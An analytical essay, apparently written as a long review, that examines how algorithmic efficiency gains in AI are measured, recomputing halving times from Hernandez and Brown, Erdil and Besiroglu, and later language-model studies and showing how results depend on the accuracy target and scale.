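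Koch and colleagues recommend reporting two numbers separately: the speed-up of 50 on problems that both generations of solvers can solve, and the 62% of problems that only the new generation can solve. (They print the count as 156 in one place, but 62% corresponds to 149.) Later summaries easily lose this distinction. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) cites their study, together with a newer one, for speed-ups of three to six orders of magnitude from algorithms and hardware since the early 2000s. Koch and colleagues' average speed-up from algorithms and hardware combined is about 1,000, the bottom of that range, and it covers only problems that the old solvers could finish.

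Koch and colleagues describe a linear program with 29 million variables that no solver could handle when researchers published it in January 2008. In April 2009, CPLEX solved it after 139 days. Newer software on a much larger machine needs 16.5 hours, about 200 times less, though much of that gain comes from hardware. Koch and colleagues joke that the first year brought "infinite progress". That year's speedup can't be measured, because there is no earlier solution time to compare with.

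An old solver that runs out of time would often finish eventually. Koch and colleagues found that the old programs could solve all their linear test problems, which have no whole-number requirement, given enough time and memory. In such cases, the time cap stands in for a real but unmeasured running time. An image classification network at its accuracy ceiling may never reach the target however long it trains, so a capped figure for it doesn't approximate a real value. In practice the two cases can look alike, since the old solvers took between two and 24 hours on only 14 problems, and on most of the others they either finished sooner or didn't finish.

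Hernandez and Brown also propose extrapolation. A scaling law is a formula fitted to how performance improves with compute, and for language models such a law has held over several orders of magnitude. Extending the older model's curve to the target gives an estimate of the compute needed to reach it. This estimate depends heavily on whether the formula includes a ceiling on accuracy. A pure power law, in which each tenfold increase in compute cuts the error by the same proportion, has no ceiling, so it gives a finite estimate for any accuracy below 100%. A formula with a ceiling gives no estimate for targets above it, and the ceiling is hard to determine from runs that stopped well below it.

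AlexNet shows how unstable the extrapolation can be. Its top-5 error fell from 21.2% at epoch 62 to 20.9% at epoch 90. A pure power law through those two points would reach ResNet-50's level of 7.1% after training about two trillion times as long as the original run. If the error at epoch 62 had been 21.3%, a tenth of a point higher, the estimate would be under two billion, about a thousand times smaller. A proper fit would use many separately planned runs rather than two points from one run, but any fit made on the flat part of a curve is somewhat sensitive to small changes in the readings. Hernandez and Brown recognise that such a comparison can yield an astronomical number that means little, and recommend studying the whole curve in those cases.

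### Does a new capability hide a hundredfold gain?

The 44-fold figure starts from AlexNet, so it excludes the gain from AlexNet itself. Hernandez and Brown argue that this gain is probably larger than the measured one. No earlier system had matched AlexNet's accuracy, and scaling one up until it did would presumably have taken far more compute than AlexNet used. Their second example is AlphaGo, the first program to beat top professionals at the board game Go. They suppose that scaling up DQN, an early system that learned to play video games, to AlphaGo's level could easily have taken 1,000 times as much compute or more.

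They then extend the argument back to when brute-force search was the only method available for many problems. The computation it needs can explode as the problem grows, so measured from that starting point, the progress that first made a capability possible far exceeds any later saving. OpenAI similarly writes that a breakthrough may bring the resources needed for a new capability down from "totally infeasible" to "merely high", and that later refinements make them low.

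Hernandez and Brown later cite these arguments as reasons why new capabilities might represent a gain of 100-fold or more. No measurement supports that figure, and the paper contains no calculation that leads to it. The Go example is hypothetical, since nobody ran the experiment.

They estimate that the effective compute of the largest AI training runs grew 7.5 million times between 2012 and 2018, by multiplying a 300,000-fold growth in physical compute by the 25-fold efficiency gain measured up to 2018. An extra factor of 100 would raise that estimate to 750 million. They say they are unsure whether hardware or algorithms contributed more over the period, partly because their measure leaves out new capabilities. The answer could depend on the size of that extra factor, for which they have no data.

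Measuring the factor would be difficult even with unlimited runs, because its size depends on where the target sits relative to the old ceiling. Suppose an old method has a ceiling of 80% and a new one a ceiling of 95%, and that each must quadruple its compute to halve its remaining distance from its own ceiling. In suitable units, reaching accuracy *a* then costs

C(a) = 100 / (A − a)²

where A is the method's ceiling and both accuracies are in percentage points. The multiplier is

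M(a) = [(95 − a) / (80 − a)]²

| Target | Old method's compute | New method's compute | Multiplier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 76% | 6.25 | 0.28 | 23 |
| 79% | 100 | 0.39 | 256 |
| 79.9% | 10,000 | 0.44 | about 23,000 |
| 79.99% | 1,000,000 | 0.44 | about 2.3 million |
| 80% | never reached | 0.44 | none |

The compute the new method needs hardly changes in the last four rows, so nearly all the growth in the multiplier comes from the old method nearing its accuracy ceiling. The multiplier passes 100 at a target of 78.3% and 1,000 at 79.5%, only 1.2 points higher. The exponent in the formula is invented, but the multiplier grows without limit whenever the old method's accuracy follows a smooth curve that levels off below the new method's ceiling. In a milder, real example, the speed-up from MosaicML's ResNet-50 recipes rose from about 4.6 to 7.1 as the target neared the older settings' highest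 accuracy.

Erdil and Besiroglu make the general point about targets in both directions. At an easy target, more compute soon brings early models within reach, so better algorithms seem to matter less. At a hard one, early models might need arbitrary amounts of compute, and algorithms then seem to explain almost all of the gain. (The model they fitted to published results has a ceiling as well, set by the amount of training data.)

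Despite these objections, Hernandez and Brown's argument is right in direction. A multiplier that starts from the first network to reach a target can't include the progress that got it there, and the results for shortcuts and for ResNet-50's recipes show that such progress is real. But not all of it is algorithmic. In the digit experiment, extra images alone removed about a third of the old network's mistakes. To support the statement that AlexNet was worth "at least 100-fold", the paper would need to name a predecessor, measure its cost curve and use a target below its accuracy ceiling, and it does none of these.

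## What halving times does a fitted model give for targets from 60% to 88%?

When no old network can reach a target, a formula fitted to many published results can still give an estimate. Erdil and Besiroglu fitted such a formula in 2022 and found that better algorithms halved the compute needed for a given top-1 accuracy about every nine months, with a 95% interval of 4 to 25 months. Across the five targets they calculated, the halving time fell from 7.72 months at 60% accuracy to 0.67 months at 88%. About two-thirds of that drop comes between 84% and 88%, and the formula's accuracy ceiling for networks trained only on ImageNet stays below 88% until about 2023. Between 60% and 84% the halving time changes only 1.4-fold, and the data are too weak to rule out no change.

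### The networks behind the fit

Erdil and Besiroglu extended a dataset that Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues (2020) had collected from published papers in *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*, and trained no networks themselves. They say the original dataset contained 124 networks, but the summary by Thompson and colleagues lists 166 ImageNet models, with compute figures of some kind for at most 70. Erdil and Besiroglu don't report how many models remained after their own additions and exclusions. Epoch AI describes the final dataset as "over a hundred" models.

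They left out three kinds of result:

- Beyond the top three models in any one paper, they dropped the rest.
- They dropped re-implementations of earlier networks, because they found the reported accuracies unreliable and because newer software might have helped the copies.
- They dropped networks designed by automated search, which they expected to respond differently to extra compute.

The last rule probably excludes EfficientNet, the newest network in both of Hernandez and Brown's training comparisons. The rest of those comparisons used re-implementations, which another rule excludes. The two studies therefore share very little data, although both describe progress on ImageNet over roughly the same decade.

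Most papers don't report total training compute, so Erdil and Besiroglu estimated it. When a paper described the network and the number of epochs, they counted operations, with the usual factor of 3 for the forward and backward passes. Otherwise they multiplied the training time by the number of processors, the peak speed of each processor and the share of that speed used. They often had to assume this share, and usually chose 30%.

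### Accuracy as the product of two terms

The formula treats accuracy as a compute term multiplied by a data term. Each term lies between 0 and 1, and each can improve from year to year as algorithms improve:

accuracy = σ(g) × σ(h)

g = 0.889 + 0.159 t + 0.154 ln(c)

h = 1.783 + 0.019 t + 0.063 ln(d)

Here t is the number of years since 2012, c is training compute as a multiple of AlexNet's, and d is the number of training images as a multiple of ImageNet's 1.28 million. The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x) converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. Erdil and Besiroglu chose this form partly because it behaves much like the scaling laws already fitted to language models, in which one part of the error shrinks as model size increases and another shrinks as the amount of data increases.

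A few cases, calculated from the published coefficients, show how the formula works:

| Case | Compute term | Data term | Predicted top-1 accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlexNet's compute and images, 2012 | 0.709 | 0.856 | 60.7% |
| Ten times the compute, 2012 | 0.776 | 0.856 | 66.4% |
| Ten times the images, 2012 | 0.709 | 0.873 | 61.9% |
| AlexNet's compute and images, 2019 | 0.881 | 0.872 | 76.8% |

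The first prediction is a little below the 63% that Erdil and Besiroglu give for AlexNet. In the last row, seven years of better algorithms add 16 points with no extra compute or data, and nearly all of that gain comes through the compute term.

Accuracy also can't exceed the data term, because the compute term is at most 1 however much compute a network gets. For a network trained on ImageNet's own images, this limit is 85.6% in 2012 and rises by about 0.2 percentage points a year.

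### The nine-month average

In the formula, a year of algorithmic progress adds 0.159 to g, and doubling compute adds 0.154 × ln 2, or 0.107. Algorithmic progress therefore has the same effect as doubling compute every 0.107 / 0.159 years, or 8.1 months.

The published halving time of 8.95 months is a bootstrap average. Erdil and Besiroglu drew new samples from their dataset, refitted the formula to each and averaged the resulting halving times. A few samples with very slow progress pull that average up. The 95% interval runs from 3.55 to 25.40 months.

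Stating the interval in months can make the uncertainty look smaller than it is. Over the seven years from AlexNet to EfficientNet, a halving time of 8.95 months implies a gain of about 670-fold, while the ends of the interval imply gains of about 10-fold and about 13 million-fold.

Erdil and Besiroglu also write that algorithms expand the effective compute budget by the equivalent of about 101% a year. This is a growth rate in natural logarithms, so it corresponds to a 2.7-fold increase each year, or a doubling in a little over eight months, rather than the 12 months that an ordinary 101% growth rate would imply. The figure therefore agrees with their other results.

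This calculation does not use an accuracy target. The average uses only the compute term, where a year of progress replaces the same fraction of compute at every accuracy. Any dependence on the target must come from the data term.

Erdil and Besiroglu also divided the gains in accuracy among algorithms, compute and data. The formula isn't additive, so the credit each factor gets depends on the order in which one changes them. They averaged each factor's credit over all possible orders, which gives its Shapley value, a measure from game theory.

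| From | To | Algorithms | Compute | Data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlexNet | ResNet-50 | 64.9% | 35.1% | none |
| AlexNet | ViT-e | 41.6% | 43.6% | 14.8% |
| ResNet-50 | ViT-e | 34.1% | 40.9% | 25.0% |

The share for algorithms is smaller for ViT-e, the most accurate of the three networks. This is compatible with their argument that a hard target makes algorithms seem to explain almost everything, because the two measures differ. The Shapley shares are based on the compute and data each network actually used, and ViT-e used far more of both than AlexNet. The fixed-target measure instead depends on how much compute the old method would have needed to reach the target by itself.

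(The paper prints the fall in error from AlexNet to ResNet-50 as 23.7 points. Its other rows imply 13.8, so the printed figure is probably a slip.)

### The table by target

In an appendix, Erdil and Besiroglu give estimated halving times for five top-1 targets. The last column below is calculated from their estimates and shows the total efficiency gain if each rate lasted for seven years.

| Top-1 target | Halving time | Efficiency multiplier over seven years |
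| --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 7.72 months | 1,900 |
| 70% | 7.46 months | 2,500 |
| 80% | 6.71 months | 5,900 |
| 84% | 5.35 months | 53,000 |
| 88% | 0.67 months | more than 10^37 |

From this they conclude that threshold-based estimates like Hernandez and Brown's might vary by "around a factor of ten", and Epoch AI repeats the phrase in its summary. The ratio of the first row to the last is 11.5, but it falls to 1.4 if the last row is excluded.

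Even a 1.4-fold change in halving time changes the multiplier over seven years from 1,900 to 53,000. But a rate like the one in the last row cannot have lasted for years. AlexNet's training run took fewer than 10^18 operations, so a cut by a factor of 10^37 would leave less than one operation.

These halving times appear to come from the fitted formula, whose published coefficients closely reproduce the first four rows. Hernandez and Brown measured the compute that particular networks used, so the table also doesn't test their method directly. The tenfold difference in the table therefore shows how the formula behaves near its ceiling, but it isn't evidence that retraining real networks at several targets would give rates that far apart.

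### Why the halving time falls near the ceiling

The derivation takes a few lines. Write S for the data term and *a* for the target. To reach the target, the compute term must equal *a*/S, which requires

g = ln[a / (S − a)]

Two things change over a year. Progress in the compute term raises g by 0.159 for free. Progress in the data term raises S by 0.019 × S(1 − S), and a higher S lowers the g that the target requires. The compute needed for the target therefore falls at the yearly logarithmic rate

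r(a) = [0.159 + 0.019 × S(1 − S) / (S − a)] / 0.154

and the halving time in months is 12 × ln 2 / r(a), or about 8.3 / r(a).

The target a appears only in the second term's denominator, S − a, which is the distance between the target and the ceiling. When that distance is large, the second term has little effect on the halving time. As the target approaches the ceiling, the term grows without limit and the halving time approaches zero.

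In 2012, for example, a 60% target is 0.256 below the ceiling, and the second term adds only 0.009 to the first term's 0.159. An 84% target is 0.016 below the ceiling, and the second term adds 0.146, nearly doubling the rate. The term is larger near the ceiling because each further tenth of a point takes far more compute there, so raising the ceiling by a tenth of a point saves far more.

The appendix doesn't give the year or the number of training images behind its table. Here are the results for ImageNet's own images in two different years:

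| Top-1 target | Published | Formula, 2012 (ceiling 85.6%) | Formula, 2017 (ceiling 86.7%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 7.72 | 7.6 | 7.7 |
| 70% | 7.46 | 7.4 | 7.4 |
| 80% | 6.71 | 6.4 | 6.7 |
| 84% | 5.35 | 4.2 | 5.4 |
| 88% | 0.67 | above the ceiling | above the ceiling |

The 2017 column matches the first four published rows to within a tenth of a month, so the table probably describes the middle of the period or an average over it.

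The 88% row can't come from the same calculation. With ImageNet's images, the ceiling doesn't reach 88% until about the beginning of 2023, after the paper came out. Before then, no amount of compute reaches 88% under the formula, so there is no halving time to calculate.

The halving time for the 88% target is 0.67 months only if the ceiling is 88.1%, about a tenth of a point above the target. In the formula, the ceiling reaches that level in mid-2023, or in 2017 with about seven times as many training images. Raising the ceiling by another tenth of a point would increase the halving time to about 1.2 months. For the same target, the halving time would be 1.9 months by 2025 and 4.3 months by 2030 because the ceiling moves further above the target, even though nothing in the formula slows down.

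More data has the same effect. With a hundred times as many images as ImageNet, the ceiling in 2017 would be 89.7%, and the halving time at 88% would be 4.9 months. The formula then gives 7.8 months at 60%, which is 1.6 times as long, rather than 11.5 times. These figures apply to researchers who could train on large outside collections. For those limited to ImageNet, the best accuracy was about 87%, according to Erdil and Besiroglu, so the 88% row describes a target that none of them had reached at the time.

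### How well the data support a difference between targets

The target affects the halving time only through one coefficient, the 0.019 by which h grows each year. Its interval runs from −0.036 to 0.089, so the coefficient is not statistically distinguishable from zero. (The paper labels the coefficient intervals 95% in one place and 90% in another.) If the coefficient were exactly zero, the second term in r(a) would be zero too, and every target below the ceiling would have the same halving time of 8.1 months.

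The next table shows the results, in months, of putting the ends of the interval into the formula for 2012 while keeping the other coefficients fixed. A real refit would change those coefficients too, so the figures are only a rough guide.

| Top-1 target | Coefficient −0.036 | Coefficient 0 | Coefficient 0.019 (estimate) | Coefficient 0.089 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 9.0 | 8.1 | 7.6 | 6.3 |
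| 70% | 9.8 | 8.1 | 7.4 | 5.6 |
| 80% | 16.0 | 8.1 | 6.4 | 3.6 |
| 84% | compute needed rises | 8.1 | 4.2 | 1.5 |

At the lower end of the interval, the pattern reverses and progress is slower at harder targets. At 84%, newer methods need more compute than older ones because the accuracy ceiling falls over time. Few people would believe this of image classification, but the fit alone doesn't rule it out.

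The ceiling is also uncertain. The starting value of h, 1.783, has an interval from 1.194 to 2.315, which puts the 2012 ceiling anywhere from 77% to 91%. Even 80% would be unreachable in 2012 with the lowest value. With the highest, 88% would be reachable and have a halving time of about six months, again with everything else unchanged.

The data give little information about these two numbers because so many of the networks trained on the same 1.28 million images. Erdil and Besiroglu found that, without extra constraints, about 5% of their bootstrap samples produced unrealistic values for the effect of data. They therefore gave each coefficient a prior that mildly favors values near zero. The prior on the yearly coefficients is wide compared with 0.019, so it probably isn't why that estimate is small. Even with the priors, in 2% to 5% of cases, depending on the exact model, the fit settled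 on a quite different set of coefficients that explained the data about as well.

A formula with no ceiling on accuracy gives the same halving time for every target. Thompson and colleagues fitted one to 51 of their ImageNet models, with error falling as a fixed power of compute and by a fixed percentage each year. They found that three years of algorithmic progress were worth a tenfold increase in compute, which is a halving time of 10.8 months. They measured the compute of a single pass through the network, so the figure isn't strictly comparable with one for training. They also suspected that the gain might apply more to accuracies already reached than to new records.

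In one formula the halving time falls sharply near 88%, while in the other it stays constant up to 100%. This difference comes from the formulas themselves, which the researchers chose before fitting any data. Including some kind of accuracy ceiling is more realistic, given how retrained networks level off, but it makes the results at high targets depend on exactly where the ceiling lies.

### One slope for every year

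The formula's coefficient on compute is 0.154 in both 2012 and 2022, so each doubling of compute adds the same amount to g whatever the method. In this formula, algorithmic progress can reduce the compute needed to reach a given accuracy and raise the maximum accuracy, but it can't make accuracy respond more strongly to compute.

As a result, the fitted curves for two different years never cross. Because both yearly coefficients are positive, newer methods are more efficient at every accuracy. The curves of real networks can cross, as those of GoogLeNet and ResNet-50 do.

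Erdil and Besiroglu discuss this problem. Some improvements help at any scale, while others help only when there is plenty of compute. They compare the second kind to an algorithm whose running time grows slowly with the size of the problem but which has a large fixed overhead, so a cruder algorithm is faster on small problems. In Karpathy's reconstruction of the 1989 digit reader, a miniature vision transformer did badly when given the same compute as the old convolutional network, although vision transformers later became some of the best large networks. Erdil and Besiroglu therefore use networks at the scale at which their developers published them. This tests each design at a scale that suits it, but it gives little information about how a recent design would perform with AlexNet's compute, and the 60% row depends on that information.

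More flexible formulas might not have settled the matter. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) applied the approach to text and tried three versions in which the effect of scale could differ or change over time. These predicted held-out results almost as well as the version with fixed slopes, so the data weren't enough to tell which was right. The choice matters because, as *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues, the measured rate depends on the baseline when gains depend on scale.

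The formula also assumes that progress ran at a constant pace. Erdil and Besiroglu would have preferred a separate estimate for each year, but most of their networks came from the later years, so the estimates would have been too noisy. They ask readers not to conclude that the pace was constant. Epoch AI also warns that the curves in its plot of the compute needed to match well-known networks over time are predictions and may extend beyond the range in which the model is valid.

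### Why nine months and not sixteen

Hernandez and Brown found a halving time of 16 months at AlexNet-level accuracy, nearly twice the fitted average. Erdil and Besiroglu call their own result consistent with this "yet slightly shorter" and offer two reasons for the difference.

The first explanation is that AlexNet's accuracy is an easy target, which makes algorithmic progress look slow, but their table doesn't support this as the main explanation. At a 60% target, close to AlexNet's accuracy, the halving time is 7.72 months, less than half of 16 months. Lowering the target further wouldn't account for the difference, because the formula can't give a halving time above 8.1 months.

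The formula's halving times differ from Hernandez and Brown's at both of their accuracy targets, but in both cases the halving time changes little from one target to the other. The formula gives roughly 7.1 months at ResNet-50-level accuracy (about 76% top-1) and 7.7 months at AlexNet-level, a difference far too small for Hernandez and Brown's measurements to detect.

The second reason is software. Better libraries for running neural networks on graphics chips allow more training in the same time. Erdil and Besiroglu say their approach captures this, while Hernandez and Brown's may not. They also suspect that re-implementing the old networks with modern libraries gave those networks an unfair advantage.

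Hernandez and Brown counted operations, and a faster library doesn't change the number of operations in a training run, so AlexNet gets no advantage in FLOPs from running on faster software. They leave out gains from faster software, and list this among the reasons their estimate may be too low.

Erdil and Besiroglu's data can include software gains only where they estimated compute from training time. If a new library lets a network use 60% of a chip's peak speed but they assume 30%, their estimate is half the true number of operations, and the network looks twice as efficient as it is. They don't report how many of their estimates used this method. To explain the whole gap over seven years, the error would have to affect every network and grow about 15-fold, for instance because actual chip use rose from 6% to 90% of peak speed. Software may explain part of the gap, but it is unlikely to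 explain all of it.

Excluding EfficientNet doesn't explain it either. If Hernandez and Brown's series had ended with ShuffleNet v2 in 2018, the halving time would still have been about 16 months.

A direct comparison suggests that the formula underestimates the compute needed for low targets. For 60% top-1 accuracy in 2019, it gives a training compute of 1.8 × 10^14 FLOP. Hernandez and Brown's most efficient network, EfficientNet-b0, used 6.0 × 10^15 FLOP, about 33 times as much, to reach what was probably a slightly easier target. The formula's figure is enough for one pass through ImageNet with a network that uses about 47 million FLOPs per image. EfficientNet-b0 uses eight times as many FLOPs per image and needed four passes.

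Tuning could close some of that 33-fold gap, since nobody optimised EfficientNet-b0 to stop at AlexNet's accuracy, but it seems very unlikely to close all of it. The more plausible explanation is that researchers rarely publish new networks that only match AlexNet, so there are few recent results near that accuracy to constrain the formula.

Statistical uncertainty alone could also explain the difference between 9 and 16 months. A halving time of 16 months would require the yearly coefficient in the compute term to be about 0.08 instead of 0.159, which is within the coefficient's reported interval of 0.028 to 0.212. Epoch AI notes in its summary that 16 months lies within the 4-to-25-month range and calls the two estimates consistent. For AlexNet-level accuracy, the measured 16 months is the better figure because it comes from networks trained to that accuracy.

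### Use since 2022

*GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, still uses the nine-month estimate. It takes its rate for computer vision, 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, from the 2022 paper. That is a 2.5-fold gain a year, or a halving time of nine months. *GATE* gives no accuracy target for this figure, which is consistent with how Erdil and Besiroglu calculated their average.

*Estimating Idea Production* (2024) estimates how strongly research effort translates into better computer vision software, with a 90% interval of 0.82 to 2.42 for that return, but it gives no new halving times by target. As of 2026, nobody appears to have published a refit of the 2022 table with newer networks or with a compute slope that can change over time.

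## Do language models show the same dependence on the target?

In language models, the measured gain depends on the target only for some innovations. In small controlled experiments, the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, needed 7.9 times less compute than an older design to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Four later improvements to the Transformer gave much the same small gain at both targets. The gain grows at harder targets when a new method gets more out of each extra unit of compute than the old one did.

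A language model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Its loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen, so a harder target is a lower loss. Some loss, called the irreducible loss, remains however good the model gets, because nobody can fully predict what a writer will put next.

### Removing one innovation at a time

Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT ran these experiments for *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, which they published in November 2025 and have since revised. They wanted to explain an estimate by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) that the compute needed for a given performance fell 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023.

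The researchers started with a modern Transformer with 3.6 million weights, replaced one component at a time and retuned the learning rate. The target was a loss of 5.3, the lowest that every version could reach.

| Modern component | Alternative | Efficiency multiplier |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Normalising signals before each block | Normalising them after it | 1.87 |
| AdamW optimiser | Stochastic gradient descent | 1.67 |
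| Rotary encoding of word positions | Sinusoidal encoding | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU activation function | GeLU | 1.17 |
| Cosine learning-rate schedule | Other common schedules | less than 1.05 |

These gains don't multiply. Gundlach and colleagues also built a "retro" Transformer that reversed four post-2017 changes at once, in normalisation, position encoding, activation function and schedule. Multiplying the separate gains gives a predicted 3.55-fold difference, but the measured difference was 1.33-fold. They compare this to a Model T engine, which would probably run worse in a modern car than it did in the Model T. The 1.33 figure comes from curves fitted across many model sizes, while individual training curves give 2.7, so the result depends on how the curves are read, as it did for ImageNet.

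The second experiment varied the scale and compared Transformers with an older design, the LSTM (long short-term memory), which reads text one token at a time and keeps a running memory. Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs of 1.6 to 20.5 million weights and Transformers of 1.6 to 29 million on the same collection of web text, tuning the learning rate separately for each design. They then fitted a curve to the best loss each design reached at each amount of compute.

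### An example with two power laws

The fitted curves have the form

L − 1.9 = A × C^(−α)

where L is the loss, 1.9 is the irreducible loss, C is training compute in FLOP, and A and α are constants for each design. On logarithmic axes this is a straight line with slope −α. The LSTM has A = 39.7 and α = 0.067, and the modern Transformer has A = 86.2 and α = 0.093. Solving for compute gives

C(L) = [A / (L − 1.9)]^(1/α)

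and dividing the LSTM's compute by the Transformer's gives

M(L) = constant × (L − 1.9)^(−p), with p = 1/0.067 − 1/0.093 ≈ 4.2

If the two slopes were equal, p would be zero and the formula would not depend on the target. With these slopes, halving the reducible part of the loss multiplies M by about 18.

| Target loss | LSTM compute (FLOP) | Transformer compute (FLOP) | Efficiency multiplier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
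| 5.3 | 8.5 × 10^15 | 1.3 × 10^15 | 7 |
| 4.9 | 5.5 × 10^16 | 4.8 × 10^15 | 11 |
| 4.4 | 8.4 × 10^17 | 3.4 × 10^16 | 25 |
| 3.9 | 2.3 × 10^19 | 3.8 × 10^17 | 62 |
| 3.4 | 1.7 × 10^21 | 8.3 × 10^18 | 210 |

The first and third rows correspond to the published multipliers of 7.9 and 29, but are slightly lower because the published constants are rounded. The retro Transformer's slope of 0.089 is close to the modern one's 0.093, so moving the target from 5.3 to 4.4 would increase the gain from the four later changes by only about 16%, while it raises the LSTM-to-Transformer gain more than threefold.

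The lower rows are much less certain. At the planned 40 tokens per weight, the largest LSTM would have used about 10^17 FLOP, so every LSTM figure from 4.4 down, including the one behind the published 29, appears to come from extending the fitted line past the data. The LSTM's slope may also be too shallow. Gundlach and colleagues found little earlier work on how to scale LSTMs, and they say better settings might narrow the gap. They also cite mixed evidence on slopes. In several studies the choice of network or optimiser hardly changed the slope, but in one on speech, Transformers again had a steeper slope than LSTMs.

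The fit also gives both designs the same irreducible loss, so the LSTM can reach any target the Transformer can, though it may need enormous amounts of compute. The experiment therefore tests only the difference in slope, not the effect of the accuracy ceilings that limit older image classifiers.

### How much of the total gain depends on scale

Gundlach and colleagues identify a second scale-dependent change in how developers divide compute between a larger model and more training text. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended putting most of any extra compute into model size. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that model size and text should grow equally, a rule known as Chinchilla scaling after their model. To compare the two rules, Gundlach and colleagues assume the Chinchilla loss formula is correct and calculate how much compute the Kaplan rule would waste.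 They did no new training runs for this comparison.

The paper's formula gives a multiplier of about 2.6 at 10^16 FLOP, 1.0 at 10^19, 3.7 at 1.3 × 10^22 and 18 at 10^24. The Kaplan rule is nearly optimal around 10^19 FLOP and wastes more compute as the budget moves away from that point in either direction.

To estimate the total gain by 2023, Gundlach and colleagues extended all these curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for a notable model of that year:

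| Source of gain | Efficiency multiplier at 2023 scale |
| --- | --- |
| LSTM to Transformer, with Kaplan scaling | 352 |
| Kaplan to Chinchilla scaling | 3.7 |
| Changes with the same gain at every scale | 2.6 |
| Total | 3,360 |

The two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. MIT FutureTech's *Linkpost on the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a summary of the first version by Gundlach's own laboratory, gives 91% for the larger training runs of 2025. At 10^16 FLOP, the total gain from 2012 to 2023 is only about 20-fold, which means the compute needed halved about every two and a half years, compared with every 11 months at the 2023 scale.

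The share of progress from the two scale-dependent changes is more robust than the total. The total was 6,930 in the first version. Making the gap between the two slopes 25% smaller or larger can move the revised total as low as 485 or as high as 35,860, even if the curves still match the measured loss at 10^16 FLOP. The two changes remain the largest source of progress throughout that range.

### The rate depends on the baseline

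A difference in slope can also look like steady invention. Suppose developers keep using one modern Transformer, with a mixture-of-experts design that uses only part of the network for each token, and increase only its compute, by about fourfold a year. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that its advantage over an LSTM would grow by about 63% a year, equivalent to a halving time of 17 months. Its advantage over an ordinary Transformer would stay at twofold, so the rate of progress measured against that baseline would be zero.

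In the language example, the target gets harder every year as compute grows, so M rises, as the table above shows, even without any new idea. This can't happen in a comparison like Hernandez and Brown's, where the target is fixed and two unchanged methods always give the same multiplier.

### Models that assume the same gain at every scale

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues' main model leaves no room for this effect. It gives each year's progress the same compute multiplier at every scale, as Erdil and Besiroglu's formula nearly does for images. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, make the same assumption with newer data. They combine scores from 38 benchmarks into one capability score for each of 179 models, then write

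capability = k × ln(compute) + b

Better algorithms raise b, while k, the benefit from more compute, stays the same. The compute needed therefore falls between two years by a factor of e^(Δb/k), which doesn't depend on the capability target. With k = 0.168 and b rising by 0.297 a year among the most capable models, the compute needed falls about sixfold a year, halving in under five months.

If k changed as well, the target would return to the formula. For an old and a new method at capability *c*,

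ln M(c) = (c − b_old) / k_old − (c − b_new) / k_new

and M would rise with *c* whenever the new method had the larger k. Ho, Denain and colleagues acknowledge that compute needs might fall faster at 10^25 FLOP than at 10^21, but they had too little data to test it. Their k comes from three generations of Meta's Llama models, with four models in each. The separate values are 0.18, 0.20 and 0.12, and using each in turn gives yearly gains of 5, 4 and 20 times. Taken literally, the low value for the newest generation would mean that gains shrink as the target rises, the opposite of the LSTM result. Four models per generation are too few to support that, and the researchers themselves distrust the figure.

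### Replies in 2026

Anson Ho, the lead author of both fixed-slope papers, largely accepts the criticism. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, he writes that scale dependence probably explains a large share of the measured gains, and that nearly all earlier estimates, including his own, were therefore misleading. But he calls the five-order-of-magnitude extrapolation from tiny models "heroically" long and says the difference in slope might change with scale. He also notes that models improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by scale-dependent algorithms.

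Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, goes further and calls the 2024 study's eight-month halving time mostly an artefact of its method. One commenter doubted this because the 2024 data include many models of different years and sizes, so a statistical fit could in principle separate the effect of time from that of compute, although the two rose together so closely that the results are noisy. Another commenter listed more than a dozen newer techniques that Gundlach and colleagues hadn't tested. A co-author replied that their paper covers only innovations up to early 2023, the same period as the estimate they were trying to explain.

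Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* uses the first version's figures to separate the two effects. Between 2017 and 2025, efficiency rose about 21,400-fold along the path of growing compute but only 155-fold with compute held at 10^18 FLOP. The halving time is about 7 months in the first case and 13 in the second. Almost all of the 155-fold gain comes from the switch to Transformers. Forethought also argues that scale dependence may be stronger than Gundlach and colleagues estimated. They gave mixture-of-experts a constant twofold gain, taken from earlier work, but two other studies found gains that grow with compute, though they disagree on the size, with one estimating 7-fold at 10^22 FLOP and the other 20-fold at 10^20.

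### Estimates at different capability levels

These experiments measure loss, which few users care about directly. In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, Scher (2025) instead used scores on the Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks compiled by the testing company Artificial Analysis. For each score, he listed the models that reached it with less training compute than any before them and drew a line through them. He did the same for the price per million tokens of running a model. The halving times below are calculated from the slopes of his lines.

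| Index score | Models setting a compute record | Yearly fall in training compute | Halving time (months) | Yearly fall in token price |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 7 | 16-fold | 3.0 | 3-fold |
| 10 | 3 | 70-fold | 2.0 | 13-fold |
| 15 | 6 | 11-fold | 3.5 | 31-fold |
| 20 | 8 | 9-fold | 3.9 | 20-fold |
| 25 | 7 | 210-fold | 1.6 | 37-fold |
| 30 | 5 | 17-fold | 3.0 | 430-fold |
| 35 | 5 | 26-fold | 2.6 | 800-fold |
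| 40 | 6 | 17-fold | 3.0 | 970-fold |
| 45 | 6 | 30,000-fold | 0.8 | 530-fold |
| 50 | 2 | 2-fold | 11 | 210-fold |
| 55 | 2 | 11-fold | 3.4 | 30-fold |
| 60 | 2 | 6-fold | 4.8 | 63-fold |

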